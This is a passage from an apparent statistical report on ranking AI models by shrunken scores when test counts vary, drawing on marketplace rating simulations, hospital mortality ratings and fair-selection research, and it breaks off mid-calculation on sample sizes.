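*Making the cut* (Henderson and Newton, 2013) finds that ranking by posterior mean fills the top of the list with too many heavily measured units. Henderson and Newton want the reported list of top units to overlap as much as possible with the true list. That is a different goal, so their finding doesn't contradict the argument for choosing the highest shrunken score. In the example with ten models of each kind, a thinly tested model is the true best half the time but has the highest shrunken score only 28 percent of the time, because the shrunken scores of thinly tested models bunch closer to the mean.

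Their alternative, the r-value, starts from the probability that a unit truly belongs in a given top share of the group, such as the top 5 percent. They rank all units by this probability, do the same for every possible share, and give each unit the smallest share within which it ranks. This favours units with little data more than the posterior mean does, but less than the raw score. They applied the method to the free throws of 461 professional basketball players, using the same Beta model as this report's examples. Halfway through the 2013–14 season, Brian Roberts had made all 18 of his attempts. He ranked 2nd by r-value and 12th by posterior mean. He finished the season with the best percentage among players with enough successful throws to qualify for the official ranking. This is only one player, but in repeated simulations based on the full season's data, the r-value also identified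 the best shooters more reliably than the posterior mean or the raw percentage.

Ranking by the probability of beating a fixed baseline is riskier. A heavily tested model that is slightly above the baseline can have a probability close to 100 percent and rank ahead of a thinly tested one that is probably much better. Gu and Koenker constructed a case in which 85 percent of units have a true value of −1, 10 percent have 0.5 and 5 percent have 5, with very unequal noise. They compared two rules for finding the top 5 percent, both designed to keep wrong selections to 10 percent. Ranking by the probability of being above zero found 39 percent of the units with a value of 5, while ranking by the probability of being in the top 5 percent found 69 percent. Ranking by p-value has the same problem, because p-values measure the evidence for a difference and not its size.

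None of these rules is best for every purpose. Lin, Louis and colleagues derive different optimal rankings for different penalties on misclassified units. The shrunken score is the right rule for choosing a single model by its expected performance. The probability of being in the top group suits drawing up a shortlist for further tests, because those tests should include promising models with few results.

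### How far real rankings move

Shrinkage often moves a few units a long way and leaves most of the ranking nearly unchanged. Laird and Louis ranked 18 British secondary schools by the predicted exam performance of pupils with low initial ability. After shrinkage, one school fell from 1st to 14th, while no other school moved more than two places. The school that fell had taken in almost no such pupils, so its raw figure was an extrapolation with a standard error of 12.6 points, compared with 3 points or less for all but one of the others. Switching from posterior means to expected ranks then moved no school by more than one place.

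Shrinkage has similarly small effects in United States teacher evaluations that use value added, the difference between pupils' actual and predicted test scores. Among elementary school mathematics teachers in Washington, D.C., in the 2011–12 school year, 57 were in the top or bottom tenth on raw estimates, and shrinkage moved only 2 of them out. In middle schools it moved 5 of 32. The data excluded teachers with fewer than 15 pupils, and shrinkage gave the elementary teachers' raw estimates an average weight of 0.85, so large changes were unlikely.

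A slight change to a ranking can make it more accurate. Gu and Koenker simulated groups of 10,000 teachers, using a distribution of ability estimated from Los Angeles schools, and tried to identify the weakest 1 percent. Ranking by raw estimates identified 70 percent of them, and ranking by shrunken estimates identified 73 percent. For the weakest 10 percent, the figures were 82.4 and 82.9 percent. Ranking by p-value identified only 37 percent of the weakest 1 percent, so choosing an unsuitable rule reduced accuracy far more than leaving out shrinkage did.

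They found equally small gains for 3,230 American dialysis centres, which they ranked by patient mortality adjusted for how ill the patients were. Among the 4 percent of centres with the worst raw figures, an estimated 54 percent did not belong in that group. Shrinkage lowered this to 52 percent, as did ranking centres by their probability of belonging in the group. These error rates are estimates from a fitted distribution. Most of the error came from noise in the mortality figures, which no ranking rule can remove.

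The prior is likely to change rankings more when the amount of data varies more. In the full basketball season, 13 players made every free throw they attempted, so they tied for first on raw percentage. Their median number of attempts was 4, compared with 82 for the league. A leaderboard that lists models with 20 results beside models with 500 has a similar problem.

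## What happens in a marketplace when the prior is made stronger?

The calculations so far treated each model's number of results as fixed. In a marketplace, scores affect how many results a product gets, because buyers prefer well-rated products and then rate what they bought. A good product with an unlucky first rating may then sell little and have few chances to recover. In simulations by Ma and colleagues, a platform that used a stronger prior reduced the effect of such luck, making sales of equally good products more even, but it also led buyers to worse products.

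They call this a trade-off between producer fairness and efficiency. Fairness here means consistency, so equally good products should do about equally well. Efficiency means that buyers find good products. Other meanings of fairness would need other measures.

The study has several versions, and its figures come from different ones. The earliest, *Parametric Empirical Bayes for Predicting Quality in Rating Systems* (Ma, 2022), dealt only with prediction. On Amazon ratings and synthetic data, empirical Bayes predicted future ratings better overall, especially for products with few reviews, but worse for products unlike the rest. A later version addressed fairness and simulated a marketplace with data from a single video platform. Ma and colleagues posted a revision with 19 data sets in August 2024 and published the final version, also with 19, at the social media conference ICWSM in June 2025.

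In all the fairness versions, the platform fits a Beta prior to the ratings of earlier products, then multiplies both α and β by a factor η (eta). This leaves the prior mean m unchanged and multiplies the prior strength by η, so a fitted strength of 10 becomes k = 10η. At η = 0 the platform shows the raw average, at η = 1 it shows the empirical Bayes estimate, and at η = 1,000 it almost ignores a product's own ratings.

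### When all products get equal numbers of ratings

Ma and colleagues begin with what they call the fixed model, in which every product gets one rating per period, whatever its score. Each rating is a like or a dislike, and a product's true quality q is its chance of getting a like. After n ratings, the product's shrunken score is on average (km + nq)/(k + n). Subtracting q gives the bias, and the variance comes from the number of likes, which has variance nq(1 − q):

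squared bias = (k(m − q)/(k + n))²

variance = nq(1 − q)/(k + n)²

The squared bias and the variance add up to the mean squared error for a product of a given quality. Ma and colleagues measure unfairness by the variance, because it is the spread in scores among equally good products. They measure inefficiency by the squared bias, because a biased system underrates the best products and overrates the worst.

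Their first theorem says that as η increases, the squared bias never falls and the variance always does. The proof is short. The fraction k/(k + n) grows with k, so the bias grows too, unless q equals m and there is no bias at any strength. In the variance, k appears only in the denominator. (A product with q of exactly 0 or 1 has no variance to lose.)

The second theorem holds η fixed and compares products of different quality q. The squared bias is convex in q and smallest at the prior mean, because the prior shifts estimates most for products whose quality is far from that mean. The variance is concave in q and largest at q = 0.5, where a single like or dislike is least predictable.

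Together the theorems imply that no one value of η suits every product. The next table gives typical errors in points after 20 ratings, for a prior mean of 0.80 and a fitted strength of 10:

| η | Prior strength k | True quality 0.50 | True quality 0.80 | True quality 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11.2 | 8.9 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 10 | 12.5 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 25.1 | 1.5 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 29.9 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

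A simulation with real data gave a similar pattern. KuaiRec, the data set from the video platform, records how much of each video every user watched, which avoids the usual problem that people mostly rate things they expected to like. Ma and colleagues counted a video as liked if the user watched at least 40 percent of it, and took the share of users who liked it as its true quality, which averaged 0.79. They fitted the prior to 60 percent of the videos and simulated 50 periods of ratings for the other 1,331. With few ratings, the empirical Bayes estimate was less accurate than the raw average for the worst videos and more accurate for the best ones. Over all videos, the raw average had a high error early on.

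The theorems are correct, but they probably don't show a gain in fairness. All products in the fixed model have the same number of ratings, n, so the prior can't change their order. It multiplies both the expected gap between two products' scores and the noise in that gap by n/(k + n). After 20 ratings, products with true qualities of 0.90 and 0.80 have raw scores that differ by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 11 points. At η = 10, the average gap is 1.7 points and its standard deviation is 1.9. With either score, the better product is ahead 75 percent of the time, tied 12 percent of the time and behind 13 percent of the time.

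A platform could get the same improvement in consistency by showing its scores on a narrower scale. If sales depend on the order of the products, nothing changes for an unlucky seller. If sales depend on the size of the displayed gaps, a stronger prior narrows the differences in sales between equally good products, but also those between good and bad ones. Buyers who know the formula could undo the shrinkage, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that users may try to correct the displayed scores.

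Bias is also an incomplete measure of inefficiency. The raw average has no bias after a single rating, so it counts as perfectly efficient by this measure, but a buyer who relied on it would often choose badly. Moving from η = 0 to η = 1 also lowers the total error averaged over products, so a platform that cared only about accuracy, and not about fairness, would still make that change.

### When buyers follow the ratings

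The responsive model is closer to a real market. Five products are on sale at any time, and in each period one buyer chooses one of them and rates it. Each product then has a 1 percent chance of being replaced by another, which starts with no ratings even if it has been on sale before. The KuaiRec simulation used 25 videos, spaced evenly from the worst to nearly the best, and ran for five million periods. Products stay for 100 periods on average and five of them share one sale per period, so each gets about 20 ratings on average before it leaves, not the 100 that Ma and colleagues state.

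The buyers use Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing repeatedly among options of uncertain quality. For each product, the buyer draws a random number from its posterior distribution, then buys the product with the highest number. This is usually a product with a high score, but a product with few ratings has a wide posterior, so its number is sometimes high enough for the buyer to try it. The method isn't meant to describe literally how shoppers choose, but Ma and colleagues cite research by Krafft and colleagues which found that people's combined decisions in consumer financial markets closely resemble it.

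Efficiency now depends on regret, the quality lost when a buyer chooses something other than the best available product. If the best of five products has a true quality of 0.95 and the buyer takes one with a true quality of 0.80, that sale adds 0.15 to total regret. A product's selection rate is the share of periods in its lifetime in which someone bought it. Unfairness is now the standard deviation of selection rates among products of the same true quality, averaged over all levels of quality.

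In the KuaiRec simulation, as reported in the version with one data set, regret was lowest with the raw average (η = 0) and rose with every increase in η, almost tripling by η = 1,000. Unfairness fell as η rose. Buyers at η = 1,000 were choosing nearly at random, so the raw average avoided roughly two thirds of the regret of random choice. The trade-off was much more favourable when the prior was weak, because raising η from 0 to 1 or 10 made selection rates considerably more even without adding much regret.

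In the August 2024 revision, moving from the raw average to a minimal prior cut unfairness by 30 percent and efficiency by only 10 percent for some data sets. These are favourable cases, not average results. Apart from the raw average, the weakest prior in the simulations with the added data sets was η = 1, the ordinary empirical Bayes prior, so that is probably what "minimal" means.

The 18 added data sets are eight genres of books from Goodreads and ten product categories from Amazon. Their ratings are in stars, so Ma and colleagues replaced the Beta prior with a Dirichlet prior, which extends it to more than two outcomes. They found the same trade-off in all 18. These results give less independent support than 18 separate tests would, because every simulation has the same kind of buyers and the same small market. The true qualities are also less reliable than KuaiRec's, because they are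 average star ratings and many products had very few reviews. As a result, the averages cluster at whole numbers, and a book with a single five-star review would count as perfect.

### Why early luck lasts

In the fixed model, the effect of an unlucky start wears off. Suppose a product with a true quality of 0.95 gets a dislike as its first rating. If the prior mean is 0.80, the next four ratings must all be likes to bring its score back to 0.80. This is true at any prior strength, because the dislike puts the product 0.8 likes below expectation and each like makes up 0.2. The prior strength determines how far the score falls after the dislike. With a fitted strength of 10, the score falls to 0 at η = 0, to 0.727 at η = 1 and to 0.792 at η = 10.

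If ratings arrive on schedule, the four likes come within four periods or a little later. If buyers follow the scores, someone must first choose to buy the product. Undeserved low scores therefore tend to last, because they discourage the purchases that would correct them, while undeserved high scores attract purchases and soon come down. As a result, estimates of quality in such a market are too low on average, which is why Ma and colleagues stopped using mean squared error for the responsive model.

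Ranking by the raw average is harshest on products that start badly. It would require a Beta distribution with α and β both zero, which does not exist, so the simulation used η = 0.001 instead. With a prior this weak, a new product's draw is very close to 1 with a probability about equal to the prior mean, and otherwise very close to 0, so the product soon gets a trial. If its first rating is a dislike, nearly all its later draws are close to 0, and buyers almost never return to it while a rival has a better record. A video with a true quality of 0.93 has a 7 percent chance of getting a dislike as its first rating.

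Ma and colleagues measured the effect on the best quarter of videos, whose true qualities ranged from 0.92 to 0.95. Among those that sold at least four times, they compared later selection rates by the number of likes in the first four ratings. At η = 1, the selection rate of products with four likes was more than six times that of products with one. At η = 1,000, the early ratings made no difference, and all these products had a selection rate of about 0.19, close to an equal share for five products. These figures are also from the version with one data set.

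The sixfold difference involves rare bad luck. A product with a true quality of 0.93 gets exactly one like in its first four ratings about once in 800 times, and four likes 75 percent of the time. But the comparison leaves out products that never reached a fourth sale, including those hurt most by an early dislike.

In the responsive model, luck matters most for good products, whereas in the fixed model the variance was greatest for products with a true quality of 0.5. At low η, weak products consistently sell little, while some of the best products sell very well and others of the same quality hardly sell at all. Raising η reduces those differences, but the good products also sell less on average. There is one sale per period, so any sales the weaker products gain must come from the stronger ones.

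### Why a stronger prior evens out sales

Suppose two products have four ratings each. One has a single like and the other has four. A stronger prior doesn't change which of them has the higher score, so how can it help the unlucky one? The answer lies in the buyers' random draws. The next table gives the chance that a buyer draws a higher number for the unlucky product, again with m = 0.80 and a fitted strength of 10:

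| η | Score with 1 like in 4 | Score with 4 likes in 4 | Chance that the first draws higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 1.000 | almost none |
| 1 | 0.643 | 0.857 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.779 | 0.808 | 30% |
| 100 | 0.798 | 0.801 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 0.7998 | 0.8001 | 48% |

The gap between the two scores is 3/(k + 4), which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k when k is large. The standard deviation of a draw is roughly √(m(1 − m)/(k + 5)), which shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√k. As the prior gets stronger, the gap becomes small compared with the randomness of the draws, and each product's chance of being chosen approaches one half. Sales become consistent because buyers rely less on the ratings.

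The gains in fairness at high η depend heavily on how buyers choose. Buyers who always took the product with the highest score would choose the one with four likes at every prior strength, so the unlucky product would gain nothing from a larger η. When products have different numbers of ratings, a very strong prior could even favour the oldest ones, because it ranks products by their surplus of likes, which takes many ratings to build up.

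Ma and colleagues also tested less careful buyers, who pick at random among the products with the top two, three, four or five draws. The trade-off remained for groups of up to four, though the results were noisier. With a group of five, the choice was completely random, so the prior had no effect. All of these buyers choose more randomly than the original ones. Testing less random buyers would be more informative about sites that sort products by score, where many people take the top product.

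They also repeated the KuaiRec simulation with stricter definitions of a like. Requiring a user to watch 80 percent of a video put most true qualities near the middle of the scale, and requiring 120 percent, which means watching part of it twice, made most of them low. Above η = 10, a stronger prior again raised regret and lowered unfairness, but below that the results were noisy. The finding that a weak prior improves fairness with little added regret is thus best supported for markets where most products get good ratings.

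### Why the raw average had the least regret

The raw average led to less regret, which is surprising because the empirical Bayes estimate is more accurate when ratings are few. Regret depends on what people buy, though, and these buyers often don't buy the product with the highest estimate.

At η = 1, a product with four likes out of four has an expected true quality of 0.857, and a product whose only rating is a dislike has one of 0.727. A buyer who chooses between them by random draws picks the second about 20 percent of the time, losing 13 points of quality on average when that happens. The purchase also produces a rating, which helps later buyers until the product leaves the market. When buyers use the raw average, they almost never go back to the second product. This is a mistake if the product is good, but a product with a true quality of 0.95 gets a dislike as its first rating only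 5 percent of the time, and its four rivals often include another good product.

The raw average probably did well because it made buyers more decisive in a market where products don't stay long enough for much experimenting to be worthwhile. This doesn't mean raw averages are better at identifying good products. On any single sale, a buyer who took the product with the highest score at η = 1 would do best on average, provided the prior was right. Over many sales, it's less clear that this buyer would do best, because they might never try some good products.

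A live experiment suggests that a better prior can improve efficiency when an algorithm chooses the items. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Zhao, 2026) tested adjusted priors for new items in a system that selects thumbnail images for millions of users. The adjusted priors gave precise control over how much the system tries out items it knows little about, and were more efficient than a uniform prior. This is consistent with the marketplace simulations, where η changes only the strength of a prior whose mean already fits the market. A uniform prior has a mean of 0.5 regardless of how the typical item performs. If most items succeed less than half the time, it makes every new item look better than average, and the system tries it too often.

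### How much of the unfairness is luck in the ratings?

The measure of unfairness also counts differences that have nothing to do with ratings. If buyers knew every product's true quality and always chose the best one, regret would be zero, but a product's sales would still depend on which rivals were on sale at the same time. In the KuaiRec simulation, the product at the 80th percentile of quality would be the best of the five about 46 percent of the time. It would make every sale during those periods and none during the others, so its selection rate would vary a good deal from one stay in the market to the next.

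This variation is unfair by Ma and colleagues' measure, although no seller has received a misleading rating. A very strong prior also removes it by making buyers nearly indifferent to quality. Part of the trade-off between fairness and efficiency therefore comes from how Ma and colleagues define the two terms. One could measure how much of the unfairness comes from ratings by subtracting the spread that perfectly informed buyers would produce, or by comparing equally good products that face the same rivals.

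### Evidence from eBay and a music market

The simulations assume that ratings drive later sales. The best-known evidence for this comes from eBay. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed a panel of sellers over time and found that a seller's weekly sales growth fell from 5 percent to −8 percent after the first negative rating (7 percent to −7 percent in their 2006 working paper). Later negative ratings arrived 25 percent faster than the first and had much less effect.

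A prior would make a seller's score fall less after the first negative rating. Suppose the typical seller has 98 percent positive ratings and the platform uses k = 100. If a seller's first 50 ratings are positive and the 51st is negative, the score would fall from 0.987 to 0.980, while the raw average would fall three times as far, from 1.000 to 0.980. Sales might not fall any less, though, because buyers may react to the negative rating itself if they can see it.

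The drop in sales may also be only partly bad luck. In a model from an earlier working paper by Cabral and Hortacsu, a seller who loses a spotless reputation has less to protect and so makes less effort. Sales and prices fall, and further negative ratings come sooner. Their data are broadly consistent with this. If the model is right, a real decline in quality follows the first negative rating, and a prior strong enough to hide that decline would mislead buyers. Ma and colleagues' simulations don't include this effect, because they keep each product's true quality fixed regardless of its ratings.

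Products in the simulations also leave at random, but eBay sellers with lower reputations were more likely to leave. This could make early luck more harmful than in the simulations, because a good seller who gives up after a bad start never recovers. It could also help buyers, if most of those who leave deserved their low ratings. In Cabral and Hortacsu's model, sellers with poor records may also come back under a new name. On a site that shrinks scores, a seller who does this returns to the prior mean. Sellers have less to gain from this under a strong prior, because it keeps poor scores closer to the mean.

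The eBay data can't show how two equally good sellers would have fared with different luck, but an experiment can come closer. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built an artificial music market for *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. As Ma and colleagues summarise the result, showing people how often others had downloaded each song made the number of downloads much less predictable. Because the researchers controlled what people saw, this is stronger evidence than the eBay study that feedback makes success depend more on chance.

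However, the feedback in that experiment was a download count, not a rating. A platform that shrinks its average ratings but still displays sales counts would leave this kind of feedback in place. In Ma and colleagues' model, a product's sales affect later buyers only through the posterior, so changing the prior can weaken the whole effect. But changing the prior on a real site would weaken only the part that passes through the score.

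## Is shrinkage fair to a good model with few results?

Shrinkage makes scores more consistent, meaning that equally good models get similar scores whatever their luck. Ma and colleagues used consistency as their measure of fairness for marketplaces. But an evaluator who wants to be fair might also want scores to be neutral, meaning that equally good models get the same score on average, however many results each has, and shrinkage breaks this neutrality.

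Take a model with a true score of 0.85, and let m = 0.70 and k = 20. Its raw score is 0.85 on average for any number of results, but its shrunken score is not:

| Results | Standard deviation of raw score | Standard deviation of shrunken score | Average shrunken score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.0 points | 4.0 points | 0.775 |
| 50 | 5.0 points | 3.6 points | 0.807 |
| 100 | 3.6 points | 3.0 points | 0.825 |
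| 500 | 1.6 points | 1.5 points | 0.844 |

With 20 results, shrinkage halves the effect of luck but lowers the model's score by 7.5 points on average. That average reduction falls to one point with 280 results and 0.6 points with 500.

A loss of 7.5 points can put a better model behind a worse one. A rival with a true score of 0.80 and 500 results has an average shrunken score of 0.796. The better model, with its 20 results, ranks above this rival about a third of the time on shrunken scores, compared with about three quarters of the time on raw scores.

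Shrinkage raises the model's mean squared error at n = 20 from 0.0064 to 0.0072, so the gain in consistency doesn't make up for the bias here either. For a model with a true score of 0.75, it lowers the error from 0.0094 to 0.0030. With these values of m, k and n, shrinkage reduces the error for true scores between about 0.51 and 0.84. If true scores follow the Beta prior, about 90 percent of models are in that range. Another 7 percent are above it, and these are the models an evaluator most wants to find.

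The evaluator can't exempt the best models from shrinkage, because nobody knows which ones they are. Models that get 17 out of 20 have an average true score of 0.775, which is the score shrinkage gives them, and only about 12 percent of them have a true score of 0.85 or more. Raw scores are neutral, but they overrate most models that do well on a short test.

The conflict would disappear if all models had the same number of results. An evaluator could arrange this by using only the first 20 results of each model, but that would throw away 480 results for a model that has 500.

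### The dispute over small hospitals

In the United States, a similar problem led to a long dispute about hospital ratings. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, published death rates on its Hospital Compare website. Many hospitals treat only a few heart attacks a year. *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012), a report commissioned by Medicare's agency, gives the example of a hospital with two such patients. Its raw death rate can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent, but its true rate is very unlikely to be outside 5 to 25 percent. Medicare therefore adjusted for how ill the patients were and shrank each hospital's result toward the national average.

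This made nearly all small hospitals look average. In *The Hospital Compare Mortality Model and the Volume–Outcome Relationship*, Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) analysed 208,157 heart attack patients at 3,629 hospitals and found that Medicare's model significantly underestimated death rates at small hospitals. The model's predictions improved when they added each hospital's number of heart attack patients.

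Some of the same researchers later measured the size of the error. In *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* (2015), George, Ročková and colleagues fitted several models to two years of Medicare records and tested them on the following six months. They took the fifth of hospitals with the fewest heart attack patients (at most 23 each in three years) and matched each of the 1,302 patients at those hospitals in the test period with five similar patients at the busiest fifth of hospitals.

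| Deaths within 30 days | Small hospitals | Similar patients at large hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 28.3% | 19.8% |
| Predicted with one prior mean for all hospitals | 23.1% | 21.6% |
| Predicted with a prior mean that depends on patient numbers | 28.4% | 20.7% |

With a single prior mean, the model predicted a difference of 1.5 percentage points, but the observed difference was 8.5. Some of the observed difference may reflect illness that the records don't capture, and George and colleagues don't claim that low patient numbers cause deaths. But the model used the same records, and its predictions for the small hospitals were still wrong.

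The formula for the best k assumes that the amount of data is unrelated to quality, but among hospitals the two are related. No single small hospital has enough patients to reveal the error, so George and colleagues checked the predictions for all small hospitals together. They call the belief that shrinkage can do no harm an illusion, because shrinkage helps only if it moves scores toward a sensible value.

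Their solution, a prior mean that depends on hospital size, corrects the average for small hospitals but treats a good small hospital more harshly. The same would happen with AI models. If models with few results had an average true score of 0.65 and the evaluator used that as their prior mean, the model with a true score of 0.85 and 20 results would get a shrunken score of 0.75 on average instead of 0.775.

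Ash and colleagues objected that if some small hospitals perform well, it is unfair to move them too far toward a single value for small hospitals. They also worried that a hospital may have few patients because of its record of poor care, which would make patient numbers partly a result of quality, and that small hospitals may look worse than they are if the adjustment for illness fits their patients badly. They saw a strong case for using fixed attributes such as the number of beds, and asked for more study before Medicare used patient numbers. George and colleagues later found that death rates were strongly related to the number of beds too, so the link between hospital size and death rates doesn't depend on a measure that poor care could have changed.

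Ash and colleagues firmly rejected giving small hospitals an easier standard. A small hospital's score should show how it compares with all hospitals, even if the prior mean reflects its size. One member of their panel argued instead, in an abstract for an American Public Health Association meeting, that a benchmark reflecting hospital size would give good hospitals, small and large, a better chance of recognition. But patients choosing between a small hospital and a large one need to compare them on the same scale.

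The choice of prior mean can change published ratings. In *Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings*, Glance, Thirukumaran and colleagues (2020) compared Medicare's method with one that bases the prior mean on patient numbers, using 115,084 heart valve replacements at 1,166 hospitals. In hospitals with fewer than 25 cases, 1.90 times as many patients died as expected from their condition. Medicare's method gave these hospitals a median ratio of 1.02, almost exactly average, and gave 93 of them three stars out of five. With the other method, 43 of the 93 dropped to two stars and 13 to one.

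Star ratings changed for 29 percent of these smallest hospitals and 9 to 11 percent of the others. Medicare didn't publish results based on fewer than 25 cases, so the choice of prior mean would have affected mostly hospitals that it already left out. Glance and colleagues still favoured publishing results for them where the risk of a poor outcome is especially high, though they accepted that this would label some good small hospitals as poor. The ratio of 1.90 is reliable for the group but doesn't identify which hospitals are exceptions.

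### Choosing among unequally tested candidates

Suppose heavily and thinly tested models are equally good on average, and an evaluator wants to choose several of them. Emelianov and colleagues (2020) studied this kind of problem in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, using two groups of candidates whose scores are not equally noisy. They found that when the selector uses raw scores, taking the same proportion of each group improves the average quality of those chosen. Without this rule, the noisier group gets too many places because its scores are more extreme, and many of those places go to candidates who were only lucky.

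Their comparison is between raw scores and equal proportions, but shrinkage can do the job as well. Take a large group in which half the models have 20 results and half have 500, with m = 0.70 and k = 20 for both halves. The evaluator chooses the top 10 percent. If true scores and luck follow bell curves, the results are:

| Selection rule | Share of chosen models that are thinly tested | Average true score of chosen models |
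|---|---|---|
| Highest raw scores | 68% | 0.839 |
| Top 10 percent of each half | 50% | 0.848 |
| Highest shrunken scores | 32% | 0.851 |

Choosing models by their shrunken scores gives the highest average quality, but it selects 6 percent of the thinly tested half and 14 percent of the other half, although the two halves are equally good. Selecting the same proportion from each half lowers average quality by just 0.3 points and keeps about three quarters of the improvement over raw scores. An evaluator who cares about neutrality could reasonably accept that loss.

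Selecting equal proportions from each group does more harm if the groups differ in quality. Emelianov and colleagues also used data from the IIT-JEE, an entrance examination for Indian engineering colleges. They conclude that when the groups differ much less in noise than in true quality, equal proportions can lower the quality of the selection if there are few places. For hospitals like those in the Medicare data, the rule would send more patients to hospitals with higher death rates.

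Equal proportions can also backfire in the first of two selection rounds, where Emelianov and colleagues found that a fairness rule may make the final selection less equal. This could happen in the example, where the top 10 percent of each half have an average true score of 0.824 in the thinly tested half and 0.872 in the other. If further testing then reveals the true scores, most of the final places will go to models from the heavily tested half. Raw scores would let more thinly tested models through the first round, which partly makes up for their lower average.

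### Limiting how far a score can move

To keep shrinkage from moving an exceptional model's score too far, the evaluator can limit how far any score moves toward the prior mean. Efron and Morris proposed this in 1972. They found that such rules limit the expected error for individual cases and lose only a small part of the reduction in total squared error.

The next table gives mean squared errors for models with 20 results, again with m = 0.70 and k = 20. In the last column, no score moves more than 5 points.

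| True score | Raw | Shrunken | Shrunken by at most 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.0094 | 0.0030 | 0.0047 |
| 0.85 | 0.0064 | 0.0072 | 0.0065 |
| 0.95 | 0.0024 | 0.0162 | 0.0048 |
| Average over the group | 0.0100 | 0.0050 | 0.0064 |

The limit removes most of the harm to the best models and keeps 73 percent of the average gain. It raises the average score of the model at 0.85 from 0.775 to 0.807, but it also raises the scores of models that were lucky. A model with 19 out of 20 gets 0.90, while the average true score of models with that result is 0.825. The limit is therefore better suited to reporting each model's ability than to choosing a winner.

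The size of the limit is a matter of judgment. *Large Sample Inference with Dynamic Information Borrowing* (2025) gives a version of the rule for combining two data sets that lets the estimated difference between them move by at most one standard error. In the example, one standard error is about 10 points for a typical model, so among high scores that limit would affect only 19 and 20 out of 20.

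*Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (2022) points out that exceptional cases can also reduce the benefit of shrinkage for the rest of the group. A few very good models increase the estimated spread of true scores, which lowers k and leaves more luck in the scores of ordinary models. A limit alone doesn't solve this if the evaluator still estimates k from the whole group.

A heavy-tailed prior, which allows for occasional extreme true scores, addresses both problems by weakening the pull toward the mean when a score is many standard errors away from it. It is the modern approach to what *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (2025) calls the Clemente problem, after the exceptionally good hitter in the baseball example. Such a prior helps little on a short test, because even 20 out of 20 is only about three standard errors above 0.70.

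### Marking scores as provisional

An easier remedy is to keep the shrunken score and show how little evidence supports it. For a model with 17 out of 20, the evaluator could publish 0.775 with a standard deviation of 6.5 points and mark the score as provisional. For a model with 425 out of 500, the standard deviation would be 1.6 points. Readers can then see that the first model might be much better than its score, and a developer who thinks the score is too low can ask for more tests.

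Ash and colleagues recommended something similar for hospitals. Medicare noted only whether a hospital had fewer than 25 cases, and they wanted it to publish an interval around every estimate. They also considered having it publish the exact number of cases, but saw a risk to patients' privacy when that number is very small. Test results for AI models don't usually have that problem.

The label needs to contain numbers. Medicare also classed hospitals as better than, worse than or no different from the national rate. According to Glance and colleagues, more than 99.5 percent were classed as "no different" for conditions such as heart attacks. Patients could learn almost nothing from this, and they couldn't distinguish a hospital known to be average from one with too few cases to judge.

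Even with a label, an evaluator who can choose only one model still needs a rule for choosing it. If the rule is to take the highest shrunken score, a good model with 20 results will lose as often as it would without the label.

### Giving each model a chance in proportion to the evidence

A lottery would give a good model with few results some chance of being chosen. Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, argue that ranking by expected merit is highly unfair when merit is uncertain, because a candidate slightly behind on the evidence is always ranked below a rival, even though it may well be better. They propose choosing the ranking at random, with probabilities that depend on how likely each candidate is to deserve each place.

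Their definition has a parameter φ between 0 and 1. A lottery is φ-fair if, for every j, each candidate's chance of being placed in the top j is at least φ times the probability that the candidate truly belongs there. At φ = 1, the evaluator can meet this condition by drawing a score at random from each model's posterior and ranking the models by those draws, as the simulated buyers did in the marketplace study. The definition uses only the order of merit, so it ignores how much better one candidate is than another.

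Suppose one model scores 17 out of 20 and another scores 400 out of 500. Their shrunken scores are 0.775 and 0.796, and the probability that the first is better is about 40 percent. Ranking by shrunken score always puts the second model on top. A lottery with φ = 1 puts the first on top 40 percent of the time, which lowers the average true score of the top-ranked model by about 0.8 percentage points. With φ = 0.5, the first model needs to be on top only 20 percent of the time, and the loss falls to about 0.4 points.

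The lottery adds another kind of luck and makes outcomes less consistent, since two models with identical results have equal chances but one may get the place and the other may not. This is easier to accept when the evaluator makes many small decisions, such as which models to test next, because the draws even out and each test adds information. It is much harder to defend for a single decision about whether to use a model in a hospital, where the draw could select the option that the evidence suggests is worse.

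No draw is needed if the benefit or penalty can be divided. Ash and colleagues suggested dividing Medicare's penalties for hospital readmissions within 30 days. The law penalised any hospital with more readmissions than expected, however few cases it had. Suppose readmissions follow a Poisson distribution, and a small hospital expects 10 and a large one 100. If their true rates were 10 percent above expectation, the small hospital would be penalised 54 percent of the time and the large one 82 percent. If their true rates were 10 percent below expectation, the small hospital would still be penalised 29 percent of the time, more than twice as often as the large one. Under one of the alternatives Ash and colleagues proposed, each hospital would pay a share of the full penalty equal to the probability that its true rate is too high. A small hospital with an unlucky year would then pay only part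 of the penalty, but a small hospital with poor care would also pay less than a large one with the same true rate.

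## How does testing AI models differ from collecting product ratings?

A shop has to wait for buyers to rate its products, but an evaluator who wants more results can usually run more test items. At the best prior strength, k, shrinkage multiplies the mean squared error of a raw score based on n results by n/(k + n). The raw score's error is proportional to 1/n, so shrinkage improves accuracy, on average, as much as running k more items would.

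If true scores have a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 5 points, the prior strength k is 83. Shrinking scores based on 50 items is then as accurate, on average, as running 133 items and not shrinking. Exam questions are quick to run, so it is often better to run the other 83, which avoids pulling the best models' scores toward the average. Agent tasks can take hours each, and the evaluator may have no more of them, so a prior is more useful there.

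### How many items a small gap needs

Suppose two models both score about 0.70, and an evaluator wants to detect a true gap of 2 points. A common standard is 80 percent power at the 5 percent level. This means detecting a gap of that size four times out of five, and reporting a gap only one time in 20 when there is none. The true gap must then be at least 2.80 standard errors, which is 1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power. If the models answer separate items, the variance of the difference between their scores is 2 × 0.70 × 0.30/n, or 0.42/n, and the required number is

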